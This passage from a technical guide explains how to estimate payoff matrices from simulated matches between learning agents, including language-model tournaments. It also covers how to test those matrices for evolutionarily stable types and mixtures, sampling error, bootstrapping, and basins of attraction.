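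The average does not show how a type performs in each role. Suppose residents of type i and a rare newcomer of type j earn the following payoffs against residents.

| | First role | Second role | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resident i** | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| **Newcomer j** | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

If every agent takes each role half the time, j invades. But if separate populations fill the two roles, as with firms and their customers, j spreads in the first population and dies out in the second. The analysis then needs a payoff matrix for each role and a replicator equation for each population, in which a type's payoff depends on the shares of types in the other population. A type that behaved like j in the first role and like i in the second would earn 4 on average and do better than both, but this doesn't show up in the averaged matrix unless that type is included. The separate tables are therefore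 worth publishing along with the average.

### What belongs on the diagonal

The diagonal entry a_ii is the payoff that a newcomer has to beat in column i, but tournaments often leave it out. Plomecka and colleagues, for example, exclude matches between a model and itself. If the two scores in a game always add up to the same total, the missing entry can be worked out, because two copies must average half of that total. In their bargaining game, however, both players get nothing unless they agree, so the payoff of two copies depends on how often they agree with each other, which no other cell records.

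Zawadzki and colleagues define self-play as a match between two copies of an algorithm with separate internal states and independent random seeds (the numbers from which a program generates its random choices). This is enough for agents that start learning when the match begins. Agents that finish training before the match need a further precaution, because an agent trained with itself may have conventions that a separately trained copy lacks.

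In a game with two actions, both players earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the actions and earns 1 in self-play. If training is equally likely to settle on either action, two agents from separate training runs agree only half the time and earn 0.5 on average. If a rival type that first finds out which action its partner prefers earns 0.9 against these agents, it can invade a population of them, because they average only 0.5 against each other. Putting the self-play payoff of 1 on the matrix's diagonal would make the population appear to resist the rival.

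The diagonal should normally contain payoffs from cross-play, which means matches between separately trained copies. Agents in a mixed pair never benefit from shared training, so a self-play diagonal gives residents an advantage they would not have when meeting one another in the population. If the population consists of copies of one trained agent, self-play is the right measurement, but the agent type is then that trained agent and not the training method that produced it.

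In cross-play, pairs that share an agent are not independent repetitions. Ten separately trained agents form 45 pairs, but one unusual agent affects nine of them. The error in a cell's estimate depends mainly on the number of trained agents, so training more agents reduces it more than replaying the same pairs.

Some algorithms rely on a convention for choosing an equilibrium, and that convention belongs in the definition of the type. AWESOME, one of the algorithms that Zawadzki and colleagues tested, tries to reach a particular equilibrium of the stage game that all its copies know in advance. In their version, it is the first equilibrium found by a particular piece of software. Two programmers who used different software could therefore write agents that both fit the description of AWESOME but fail to coordinate. Another of their algorithms, called "determined", always plays its part in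 the equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff, which may be a different equilibrium for each of two copies.

### Keeping the runs independent

The formula s/√n assumes that the runs are independent. If every two runs in a cell have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where σ is the true standard deviation. With 770 runs, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance 8.7 times as large, so the average is no more precise than one from 89 independent runs. Reusing a few starting strategies or a few seeds throughout a cell can cause such a correlation, and the reported standard error will not reveal it.

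Counting one result several times has the same effect. Two of the games in Plomecka and colleagues' tournament are between teams of two, and the program that decided which matches to play entered each team result four times, once for every pair of opponents. In simulations, the program put the wrong model ahead in 1.68% of the comparisons it classified as settled in one game and 0.43% in the other. Counting each match once reduced these figures to 0.26% and 0.03%.

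Giving both learners in a match the same random seed can bias the average payoff as well as its error. Two identical learners that receive the same random numbers will choose the same action in every round. In the hero game, where players do well only by choosing different actions, these learners could never earn more than 1 each, while independent copies average 2.5.

Memory carried from one match to the next is harder to notice. If a program fails to reset an agent's estimates, exploration rate or stored conversation between matches, the cell average depends on the order of the matches. A simple check is to play the matches in random order and compare each cell's early runs with its late ones.

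### How many runs a cell needs

Type i resists a rare type j if a_ii is greater than a_ji, so the quantity to estimate is the margin a_ji − a_ii, a difference between two cells in the same column. The level of a column doesn't matter, because adding 10 to every entry raises all types' payoffs equally and leaves the replicator equation unchanged. An error of 0.1 in each cell is harmless if the entries in a column are 1 apart, but it can reverse their order if they are 0.05 apart.

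Suppose that payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs and that the margin is 0.05. With n independent runs per cell, each average has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The variances of two independent averages add up, so their difference has a standard error of 0.5√(2/n). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, and it is as narrow as the margin requires when

1.96 × 0.5 × √(2/n) = 0.05, which gives n = 2 × (1.96 × 0.5/0.05)² ≈ 768.

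The analyst therefore needs about 770 runs per cell. The interval for a single cell gives 384, half the number required for the comparison. Halving the margin to 0.025 quadruples the number of runs to about 3,070 per cell.

The figure of 770 runs is a minimum, because if the true margin is exactly 0.05, the estimate will fall below 0.05 half the time and the interval will then include zero. An analyst needs about 1,570 runs for an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero. Checking many margins requires still more runs. Ten types have 90 margins between a diagonal entry and another entry in its column, and on average four or five of the 95% intervals will miss the true value. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate among all 90 comparisons. Each interval then extends about 3.45 standard errors to each side, which raises the minimum from 770 runs to about 2,400.

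Such numbers are easy to reach with the simple learners of the donation game, but not with large models. One 100-hand poker match in the tournament of language models cost about $35, so 770 runs of a single pairing would cost about $27,000. (The number of repetitions in published studies of language-model agents comes up later.)

The analyst can also reduce the number of runs needed by sharing random numbers between cells instead of within one. When type i and type j each play against residents of type i, their opponents can have the same starting strategies and seeds in both sets of matches. Random variation from the opponents then largely cancels out of the difference between the two types' payoffs. If the payoffs in matching runs have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of this difference falls by half, and about 385 runs per cell are enough.

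Another method, called control variates, corrects each payoff for a measured source of luck. Wellman and colleagues describe its use in a simulated supply chain, where one run took seven hours of computing and customer demand strongly affected profits. The researchers estimated how profit depended on demand, then adjusted each result to what it would have been at the expected level of demand. This reduced the amount of simulation they needed by up to half. For learning agents, a natural source of luck to correct for is their starting strategies.

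Pilot runs can give a misleading standard deviation when a rare outcome matters. In the donation game, about 6% of selfish pairs reach mutual cooperation, so a pilot of 20 pairs has a 29% chance of including none that do. If all 20 pairs end in defection with nearly the same payoff, the estimated standard error is close to zero, and the cell's estimate looks far more precise than it is.

### Error bounds and adaptive sampling

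The calculation above relies on a normal approximation and a guess at the standard deviation. The literature on empirical games offers guarantees that need neither. If payoffs lie within a range of width c and the matrix has N entries, then Hoeffding's inequality ensures that all the estimates are within ε of their true values, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

n ≥ c² ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

In the donation game c is 3, and two types have N = 4 entries. To keep the error of every difference below 0.05, each entry has to be within 0.025. With δ = 0.05 the formula requires about 36,500 runs per cell. Bennett's inequality also uses the largest variance v among the entries:

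n ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) [c/(3ε) + v/ε²].

With v = 0.25, this reduces the number to about 4,500. Both figures are much larger than 770 because the guarantee must hold for the whole matrix at once, even under the least favourable distribution of payoffs. In the tests reported in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019), sampling methods based on such bounds estimated equilibria accurately more often than the theory predicted.

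Researchers usually state the benefit of accurate estimates in terms of Nash equilibria. If every estimated entry is within ε of its true value, each equilibrium of the true game is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated one, where no player can gain more than 2ε by switching. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) gives this kind of result as a main reason for estimating games accurately. Such results are of limited help with evolutionary stability, since a rare type can invade an approximate equilibrium by earning slightly more than the residents. But if the estimated a_ii exceeds every other entry in its column by more than 2ε, then type i is an ESS of the true game, because the errors are too small to reverse any comparison.

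*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) studies a version of α-Rank, a method that ranks agents by which of them could displace which others. In this version, only the order of the payoffs within each column matters. The paper derives a number of runs that guarantees the correct order. This number grows with the square of the ratio of the payoff range to the smallest gap between payoffs in the same column.

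Since analysts rarely know the smallest gap in advance, Rowland and colleagues also propose an adaptive procedure. It starts with a list of all the comparisons to make. After each new match, it updates the confidence intervals of the payoffs involved and removes a comparison from the list once the two intervals no longer overlap. Sampling continues until the list is empty. The no-overlap rule is cautious, and with ordinary 95% intervals it needs twice as many runs as checking whether an interval for the difference between the payoffs excludes zero. No such procedure is guaranteed to stop if two payoffs are exactly equal, like those of Mouse and Retaliator. An analyst should therefore decide beforehand on the smallest margin of interest and report anything smaller as a tie.

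An even more selective method, from *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021), chooses the match whose result is most likely to change the final ranking. In a search for stable types, one clear invader is enough to rule out type i, so the rest of column i doesn't need precise measurement. Those cells may still be needed later, because a type that is unstable alone can be part of a stable mixture.

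Tournament schedulers can reduce the number of matches needed. The one that Plomecka and colleagues use stops pairing two models once the results show with enough confidence which is stronger, and it avoided 61.7% of the matches in a full schedule. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a single strength and predicts every result from the difference between two strengths. Results against one opponent can therefore inform predictions about another, but Bradley–Terry cannot represent three types that beat one another in a circle, which is one of the patterns that an evolutionary analysis is meant to find.

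### Resampling the matrix

An error for each cell does not tell the reader how reliable the final conclusion is. A stable state depends on many cells together, and a small change in one of them may leave it intact or remove it. Resampling, also called bootstrapping, carries the uncertainty through to the result:

1. For each pairing, draw n runs at random from the n saved runs, with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all. Keep the two players' payoffs from a run together.
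2. Average the drawn runs to obtain a new matrix.
3. Apply the same stability test to this matrix as to the original.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and report the share of matrices in which each stable state appears.

Suppose that type i beats its only rival in column i by an estimated 0.05, and that payoffs have the standard deviation of 0.5 used above. Type i will be stable in about 76% of the resampled matrices with 100 runs per cell, and in about 97.5% with 770. For a mixture, the analyst should also report how much the shares vary, since a mixture may be stable in every matrix while its shares range from 20% to 60%.

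The sampling has to follow the structure of the data. If two matches share a seed with the seats swapped, they should be drawn or left out together. If the cell contains cross-play between trained agents, the analyst should draw individual agents rather than pairs of agents.

Wellman and colleagues give an example in which resampling is much more informative than a bound fixed in advance. They estimated a small auction game from 20 runs per cell. The bound guaranteed only that the entries were within about 5.6 points of their true values. To judge the estimated equilibrium, they resampled the game 50 times and calculated how much a player could gain by deviating from it. The gain averaged 0.24 points in the resampled games and was 0.01 in the true game.

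According to *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow and are not guaranteed to achieve their nominal coverage. Resampling also cannot produce an outcome that never occurred in the saved runs, such as cooperation in the 20 selfish pairs above. The survival share is not the probability that the state is stable, because if two types are exactly tied, the share could be anywhere between 0 and 100%, depending on which type happened to do better in the original runs. A tie in the underlying game also almost never appears as a tie in a noisy matrix, so a program that checks for exact equality will almost never reach the second ESS condition.

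### When pairwise cells are not enough

A matrix of pairs describes matches between two agents. If three or more play together, a type's payoff can depend on the combination of its opponents. Consider a game for three players in which each can pay 1, and all three receive 3 if at least two of them pay. Let x be the share of payers in the population. Paying changes the outcome only when exactly one of the other two players pays, which has probability 2x(1 − x). The payers' advantage over non-payers is therefore

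3 × 2x(1 − x) − 1 = 6x(1 − x) − 1,

which is positive when x is between about 21% and 79%. A population that starts above 21% moves to a stable mixture with 79% payers, and one that starts below loses its payers altogether. No matrix for two types can produce this pattern, because the difference between their payoffs is then a straight line in x and crosses zero at most once.

Such games need the heuristic payoff table described earlier. To find a type's average payoff from it, an analyst weights the rows by how likely that type is to meet each combination of opponents. In *Evolutionary Game-Theoretical Analysis for General Multiplayer Asymmetric Games*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2022) correct an inaccuracy in an earlier method, which drew all the players at random, discarded the groups without the type in question and rescaled the remaining probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma with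 payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, the earlier method gives cooperators an average of 1 rather than the correct 1.5. Zhang and colleagues instead fix one player's type and draw only the others. They extend the method to games between m players in one role and n in another, with a separate population for each role. With k types in each role, the table has C(m + k − 1, m) × C(n + k − 1, n) rows, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three types in each role and two players against three, the table already has 60 rows.

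For large groups, analysts sometimes simulate only groups in which one agent's opponents are all of the same type. With k types, this requires k² payoffs regardless of group size, and it correctly shows whether a single newcomer can invade a uniform population. But it can miss stable mixtures of types. In the three-player game, a payer earns 2 among payers and −1 among non-payers, while a non-payer earns 3 among payers and 0 among non-payers. These four payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which payers always die out, so the analysis misses the stable mixture with 79% payers.

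Payoffs measured in pairs can also be inadequate when every match has only two players, if agents learn from many partners at once. A type's behaviour then depends on the mixture of types it learned in, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's populations. An analyst can test for this by simulating a population with equal numbers of types i and j and measuring type i's average payoff. If the matrix is adequate, the result should equal ½a_ii + ½a_ij, apart from sampling error and a small correction because an agent in a finite population cannot meet itself. If the discrepancy is larger, the analyst has to measure payoffs in whole populations instead. Each simulated population then counts as one observation, however many agents it contains, because its members have learned from one another.

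## Testing the matrix for stable types and mixtures

Once the matrix is complete, finding its stable states takes only arithmetic. The tests in this section treat the entries as exact. To allow for sampling error, an analyst can repeat the tests on resampled matrices, as described above.

### A single type

Column i lists what every type earns against a population of type i, so the test of type i starts there.

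1. If another entry in the column is larger than a_ii, type i fails, because the type with that entry invades.
2. If a_ii is larger than every other entry, type i is an ESS. Mutants that mix several types can't invade either, since their payoff against i is an average of entries in this column.
3. If no entry is larger than a_ii but some a_ji equals it, compare a_ij with a_jj. Type i resists type j only if a_ij is larger.

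When two or more types tie with i, step 3 also has to cover mixtures of them. In the following matrix, V and W both tie with U in the first column.

| | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **V** | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **W** | 1 | 3 | 0 |

U resists V or W alone because it earns 1 against either, while each earns 0 against its own type. But V and W earn 3 from each other. If half of the mutants are V and half are W, mutants average 1.5 against each other, while U earns only 1 against them, so V and W can invade together.

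*Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Multiplayer Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) gives an algorithm that starts with the checks that need the least computation. It accepts a type immediately if no other type does as well against it as it does against itself. Otherwise, it tests whether each tied type can invade alone, then searches for a mixture of tied types that can. It treats payoffs as tied if they differ by less than a small tolerance, and it reports a case as unresolved if the numerical solver fails to give an answer. Ganzfried's tolerances allow for rounding error in games with known payoffs. For a matrix estimated from matches, the tolerance should be the smallest payoff difference of interest, which is usually much larger than rounding error.

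### Two types

With two types, the whole analysis depends on two margins, one from each column:

d_i = a_ii − a_ji and d_j = a_jj − a_ij.

The margin d_i is how much more type i earns than a rare j in a population of i, and d_j is the reverse. If x is the share of type i, then i's payoff minus j's payoff is

x d_i − (1 − x) d_j.

If the margins have the same sign, the two types earn the same at x* = d_j / (d_i + d_j). The signs determine which of the four outcomes introduced earlier applies:

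| d_i | d_j | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | Dominance: i takes over from any mixture (with the signs reversed, j does) |
| positive | positive | Bistability: i takes over if its share starts above x*, and j if it starts below |
| negative | negative | Coexistence: i's share settles at x* |
| zero | zero | Neutrality: the shares don't change |

For hawk–dove, x* is the stable share of 1/3 found earlier, and for the stag hunt it is the threshold of 2/3. If only one margin is zero, the sign of the other determines which type earns more. For example, when d_i is zero and d_j is negative, type i earns more in every mixture and is an ESS by the second condition.

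*Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of evolutionary game theory, calls games with bistability the "coordination class" and games with coexistence the "anti-coordination class".

### Mixtures of any number of types

A mixture is an ESS if all its types earn the same payoff, no absent type can invade, and after any small change in the shares, the part of the population that changed earns less than the rest. The test has four steps.

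1. Choose a set S of types. Game theorists call this set the support of the mixture.
2. Find the shares x_j at which every type in S earns the same payoff v. These shares satisfy Σ_j a_ij x_j = v for each i in S, and they add up to one. If the solution contains a zero or negative share, no mixture of exactly these types has equal payoffs.
3. Calculate what each type outside S earns against the mixture. If one of them earns more than v, it invades and the mixture fails.
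4. Check the second-order condition. Let z be any list of changes to the shares in S that add up to zero, with at least one change different from zero. The condition is Σ_i Σ_j z_i a_ij z_j < 0 for every such z. Mathematicians then call the matrix negative definite on these changes.

If every outside type earns strictly less than v, passing step 4 is necessary and sufficient for an ESS. A tie with an outside type needs the extra checks at the end of this section.

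For a set of k types, step 2 consists of k + 1 linear equations with k + 1 unknowns, the k shares and v. Some textbooks calculate the shares from the inverse of the payoff matrix, but solving the equations directly is safer because the matrix may have no inverse. For example, the matrix for rock–paper–scissors with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 has none, although equal shares solve the equations. If several solutions have positive shares, none of them is an ESS, as Ganzfried points out, so the analyst can move on to the next set.

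Step 4 is the second ESS condition in another form. Suppose a group of mutants has the shares y = x + z. Every type in S earns v against x, so the mutants do exactly as well against x as the residents do. The residents must therefore earn more against y than y earns against itself. The difference is

E(x, y) − E(y, y) = −Σ_i Σ_j z_i a_ij (x_j + z_j) = −v Σ_i z_i − Σ_i Σ_j z_i a_ij z_j.

Since the changes add up to zero, the term with v disappears. The difference is positive exactly when the double sum in step 4 is negative.

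For two types, the only possible change moves some share t from one to the other, and the condition becomes

a_ij + a_ji > a_ii + a_jj.

For a mixture of two types to be stable, a mixed pair must earn more in total than same-type pairs do on average. Errors on the diagonal therefore matter for mixtures as well as for single types. If an analyst fills the diagonal with self-play payoffs higher than those separately trained agents earn, the analyst can miss a stable mixture.

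Larger sets require a short calculation. Choose one type r in S as a reference and compute, for all the other types in S,

b_ij = a_ij − a_ir − a_rj + a_rr.

The next step is to replace b_ij and b_ji with their average and find the eigenvalues of the resulting table. The condition holds if all the eigenvalues are negative. Checking pairs of types first is useful because every two types in an ESS must satisfy the two-type inequality. A single pair that violates it rules out every set containing both types.

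### An example with three types

The following matrix has two ESSs, one pure and one mixed.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Y** | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Z** | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |

In column X, Y and Z each earn 1 while X earns 0, so X is not an ESS. In column Y, X earns 3 and Y earns only 2, so Y is not an ESS either. In column Z, Z earns 2, which is more than the other entries of 1 and 1.5, so Z is an ESS.

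Let p be the share of X in a mixture of X and Y. X earns 3(1 − p) and Y earns p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. These payoffs are equal when p = 1/2, and both types then earn 1.5. Z earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.8 = 1.4 against this mixture, so it can't invade. The two-type inequality also holds, because 3 + 1 is greater than 0 + 2. The half-and-half mixture is therefore an ESS.

The remaining sets all fail:

| Types | Shares with equal payoffs | Why the mixture fails |
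|---|---|---|
| X and Z | none | Z always earns 1 more than X |
| Y and Z | 5/7 and 2/7 | X earns 2.43 against the mixture, whose types earn 1.86 |
| X, Y and Z | 4/11, 5/11 and 2/11 | The pair Y and Z violates the inequality: 1.5 + 1.8 < 2 + 2 |

Starting shares decide which of the two ESSs a population reaches, and the next section works out the basins of attraction.

If Z earns 2.2 against Y instead of 1.8, X and Y still earn 1.5 each in equal shares, but Z earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 2.2 = 1.6 against them and invades. No other mixture has equal payoffs for its types and keeps out the rest, so Z is the only ESS. The mixture stops being stable when Z's payoff against Y reaches 2.0. At that point Z ties with the residents against the mixture, but earns 2 against Z while the mixture earns 1.25.

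A single cell can therefore decide whether a mixture is stable, even if it belongs to a type that isn't in the mixture. The precision required can be calculated. Let e_X, e_Y and e_Z be the errors in the three types' average payoffs against the half-and-half mixture. Errors in the cells for X and Y also shift the estimated shares. Taking this into account, the error in Z's margin of −0.1 is approximately

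e_Z + 0.1 e_X − 1.1 e_Y.

If the cell estimates are independent and each has standard error s, the margin has a standard error of about 1.05s. With a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, a 95% interval for the margin is narrow enough to exclude zero at about 107 runs per cell, which is again a minimum.

Testing the X–Y mixture requires only the payoffs of all three types against X and Y, so column Z isn't needed. Wellman and colleagues note that, in general, verifying an equilibrium takes only the payoffs of the equilibrium itself and of single deviations from it. An analyst who wants to confirm one mixture can therefore use the remaining runs on the columns of the types in it.

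### Matrices without an ESS

Every symmetric game with a finite number of strategies has at least one symmetric Nash equilibrium, so some set always gets through the first three steps. The second-order condition can still rule out all of them. Ganzfried (2025), in *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games*, cites a version of rock–paper–scissors in which a win pays 1, a loss 0 and a tie 2/3:

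| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

Each pure type loses to an invader that earns 1 against it. Two types in a mixture never earn equal payoffs, because one always beats the other. With a third of each, all three types earn 5/9, but any two of them violate the inequality, because 1 + 0 is less than 2/3 + 2/3. For example, if Rock became slightly more common, the extra Rock would earn 2/3 against itself, while the mixture earns only 5/9 against Rock.

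The result here depends only on the diagonal entry, t, which is the payoff for a tie. The double sum in step 4 equals (t − ½) times the sum of the squared changes, so the equal mixture is an ESS if t < ½, and there is no ESS if t > ½. Three learning algorithms that beat one another in a cycle can therefore coexist stably if each scores less than ½ against copies of itself.

A mixture that fails step 4 can still be stable under the replicator equation, like the equal mixture in the earlier matrix with rows (0, 6, −4), (−3, 0, 5) and (−1, 3, 0), whose first and third types violate the inequality. To find such cases, an analyst can calculate how small disturbances develop. For the types in the mixture, this requires the eigenvalues of the matrix

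J_ij = x_i (a_ij − Σ_k x_k a_kj).

One eigenvalue is always zero and can be ignored. If all the others have negative real parts, and every outside type earns strictly less than the residents, the shares return to the mixture after a small disturbance. In this example the other two eigenvalues are −0.33 ± 0.47i, so the shares spiral back to the mixture. In the rock–paper–scissors game above they are 0.06 ± 0.29i, so the shares spiral away from it.

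In *A system-centered probabilistic formalism linking multiple equilibria and biodiversity*, Nassor, Biermé and colleagues (2026) examined how often the two tests disagree. Their model describes competing strains of a disease, and its parameter μ controls how close the matrix is to one in which one type's gain is the other's loss. For each setting of the model, they generated 10,000 random matrices with ten types and tested every possible set of types. About 70% of the equilibria were dynamically unstable, whatever the value of μ. Most of the stable equilibria were also ESSs when μ was small, but more than 80% were not when μ was large.

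Matrices without exact ties have an odd number of symmetric equilibria, and Nassor and colleagues found only odd numbers in their simulations. If a program finds an even number, either it has missed an equilibrium or the matrix contains a tie. The X, Y, Z matrix has three equilibria: pure Z, the mixture of X and Y, and the unstable mixture of all three. After the change to 2.2, it has only pure Z.

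### Constant-sum and common-payoff games

The test is simpler when the stage game is constant-sum, like poker or chess, meaning that the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total c. Then a_ij + a_ji = c for every pair, and every diagonal entry is c/2. The two sides of the two-type inequality are therefore equal, so no mixture can be an ESS. Type i is an ESS only if every other type earns less than c/2 against it, which means that i beats all the others in direct matches. The earlier warning against comparing a_ij with a_ji does not apply here, because the comparison gives the same answer as comparing entries in a column. If every program in a constant-sum tournament loses to some other program, there is no ESS, however much their average scores differ.

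In a common-payoff game, the usual model of a team, both players always receive the same amount, so a_ij = a_ji. Avramopoulos (2016), in *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights*, describes the known result that the ESSs of such a game are the strict local maxima of the population's average payoff. In these games, a state is an ESS exactly when it is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, so the eigenvalues of J cannot reveal stable mixtures that are not ESSs. A population can stay at a poor convention, even if a higher maximum exists elsewhere, because any small change in the shares lowers the average payoff.

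### Neutral stability and stable sets

A type is neutrally stable if no rare mutant can earn more than it does, though some may earn the same. The test for neutral stability is the ESS test, except that when a_ji equals a_ii, type i passes if a_ij is at least as large as a_jj. For a mixture without outside ties, the double sum in step 4 may be zero but not positive.

The standard example is tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table gives average payoffs per round when the single-round payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1 and another round follows with probability 0.9.

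| | Tit for tat | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 1.4 | 5 | 1 |

Defectors can't invade a population of tit for tat, since they earn 1.4 and the residents earn 3. But unconditional cooperators earn the same as tit for tat, both against tit for tat and against one another, so selection doesn't act against them and their share can rise by chance. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) calls this "neutral invasion".

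Let c be the share of unconditional cooperators, with tit for tat making up the rest. A rare defector earns 1.4(1 − c) + 5c = 1.4 + 3.6c, while the residents still earn 3. The defector does better once c exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion: always-defect cannot invade tit for tat by itself, but it can after a neutral mutant has become common. (They also show that with no limit on the strategies allowed, such a route exists out of every equilibrium of the repeated game.)

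If a few defectors appear while c is still below 4/9, they die out, but in the meantime tit for tat earns 0.9 against them and unconditional cooperators earn 0. Each failed invasion therefore reverses some of the drift from tit for tat towards unconditional cooperation. Drift is most likely to carry c past 4/9 when defectors are absent for a long time.

A program that looks only for ESSs would correctly report always-defect as the sole ESS of this matrix, but would miss the cooperative states, in which a population could remain for a long time. An analyst should report neutrally stable types separately, along with the types that tie with them and the share at which a third type can invade.

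Tied states can be stable as a set even when none of them is an ESS. An evolutionarily stable set is a connected set of equilibria with two properties: no mutant can spread against a population in the set, and selection drives out any mutant that would take the population out of it. The shares of the types can still drift within the set.

Duplicate types produce evolutionarily stable sets. Suppose an analyst enters Z from the original example twice, as Z₁ and Z₂, perhaps because two programmers wrote the same learner. Both versions earn 2 in column Z₁ and in column Z₂, so the second condition fails and neither is an ESS. The program now reports only the mixture of X and Y. Conitzer (2018), in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, proves that no ESS can include a type whose row duplicates another's. Still, a population of Z₁ and Z₂ in any proportions drives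 out X and Y, so these mixtures together form an evolutionarily stable set.

Merging types with identical rows and columns before the test solves this problem. Duplicates are easy to overlook when the types are learners, because two rules with different parameters may behave identically at long horizons. Sampling noise makes the entries of such types differ, so types whose entries all agree within the chosen tolerance are candidates for merging.

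Tit for tat and always-cooperate cannot be merged, since their payoffs against defectors differ by 0.9. Their mixtures with c up to 4/9 also do not form an evolutionarily stable set. When c is exactly 4/9, defectors and residents both earn 3 against the residents. Against defectors, however, defectors earn 1 and residents earn 0.5, so defectors can spread from this mixture.

### Which sets can contain an ESS

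Bishop and Cannings proved in 1978 that if a game has two ESSs, the support of one can't contain the support of the other. Let p be an ESS and q another equilibrium that uses only types from p's support. All types in p's support earn the same against p, so q does as well against p as p does against itself. By the second ESS condition, p must then earn more against q than q earns against itself. So p can invade q, which contradicts the assumption that q is an equilibrium.

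Therefore, if a mixture of all the types is an ESS, it is the only one. In the X, Y, Z example, Z is an ESS, so no mixture containing Z can be one. X and Y fail as pure types, so the only other possible ESS is the half-and-half mixture of X and Y. The two-type inequality gives the same result, since X and Y are the only pair of the three that satisfies it.

These two rules greatly reduce the number of supports to check in larger matrices. With n types there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, which is 1,023 for ten types and about a million for twenty. An efficient search starts with single types and moves on to larger sets, skipping any set that contains the support of an ESS already found or a pair that violates the inequality. If a random half of the pairs in a matrix of twenty types violate it, about 350 of the million sets remain on average.

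### How hard the search can become

No known method quickly tests every large matrix for an ESS. Conitzer proves that deciding whether a game has an ESS is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Computer scientists believe this class of problems is harder than NP, in which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Checking a proposed ESS can be slow because it has to rule out every possible mixture of mutants. *On the computational complexity of evolution* (Avramopoulos, 2015) shows that this check is coNP-complete even in common-payoff games. Deciding whether any ESS exists also involves searching for a candidate to check.

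Outside types that tie with the residents make a candidate hard to check. Without such ties, the eigenvalue calculation in step 4 quickly shows whether the candidate is stable. Tied types can invade together, like V and W above, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of tied types. Conitzer's proof uses games of this kind, in which mutants that fail alone can succeed as a large enough group of mutually compatible types.

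The analyst can add the tied types to S and repeat the eigenvalue calculation. If all the eigenvalues are negative, the candidate is an ESS. If not, it may still be one, because the calculation allows the share of an absent type to decrease, when in fact it can only increase. In the U, V, W matrix, replacing the two 3s with −3 makes U an ESS, since V and W now harm each other. But the eigenvalues are still 3 and −5, so an analyst relying on the calculation alone would reject U. In such cases, the analyst has to minimise E(x, y) − E(y, y) over all mixtures y of the tied types and the residents, excluding those very close to x. Ganzfried does this with a general-purpose optimiser. In a model of signalling between cancer cells, the method found seven symmetric equilibria, three of which were ESSs.

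These hardness results have little practical effect on matrices of the size that analysts usually estimate from matches. Nassor and colleagues tested all 1,023 supports in each of 10,000 matrices, or about ten million supports for every setting of their model. A study of ten learning algorithms has only one such matrix to test, apart from resampled copies, and most of its computation goes into running the matches. Conitzer also notes that games found in practice may have structure that makes them easier than the worst case.

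With several dozen types, checking every set may be too slow even with the two shortcuts. An analyst can then run the replicator equation from many starting points and test the states where it settles. This finds stable states that attract many starting points but can miss those that attract few, so the resulting list may be incomplete.

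## Which stable state a population reaches

The X, Y, Z matrix from the previous section has two ESSs: pure Z, and the half-and-half mixture of X and Y. Either would persist once reached, but the ESS tests don't show which one a population will reach. That depends on the starting shares, the rule by which agents change type and, in small populations, chance.

### The two basins in the example

| | X | Y | Z |
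|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Y** | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Z** | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |

Let x, y and z be the population shares of types X, Y and Z. Y earns x + 2y + 1.5z on average, and Z earns x + 1.8y + 2z. Under the replicator equation, the ratio z/y grows at a rate equal to the difference between these payoffs, 0.5z − 0.2y. The ratio rises when z is above 0.4y and falls when z is below 0.4y. It stays constant on the line z = 0.4y, so no population can cross that line, and the line is the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

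Above the line, Z gains on Y until Y has almost disappeared. Z then drives out X, which earns 1 less than Z when only these two types are present. Below the line, Y gains on Z until Z has disappeared, and X and Y each settle at half of the population.

The possible population states form a triangle with a pure population at each corner. The boundary runs from the X corner to the point on the opposite side with 5/7 Y and 2/7 Z, so 2/7 of the triangle's area is on the Y side. About 29% of all starting states therefore lead to the X–Y mixture, and about 71% lead to Z.

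| Starting shares of X, Y and Z | z/y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 1 | Z |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1 | Z |
| 1%, 98%, 1% | 0.01 | X–Y mixture |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.22 | X–Y mixture |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.5 | Z |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 0.5 | Z |

The last row shows that current payoffs don't always predict the outcome. At these shares X earns 2.1, Z earns 1.78 and Y earns 1.75, while the population average is 1.794. At first X grows fastest and Z's share falls slightly, but Z eventually takes over.

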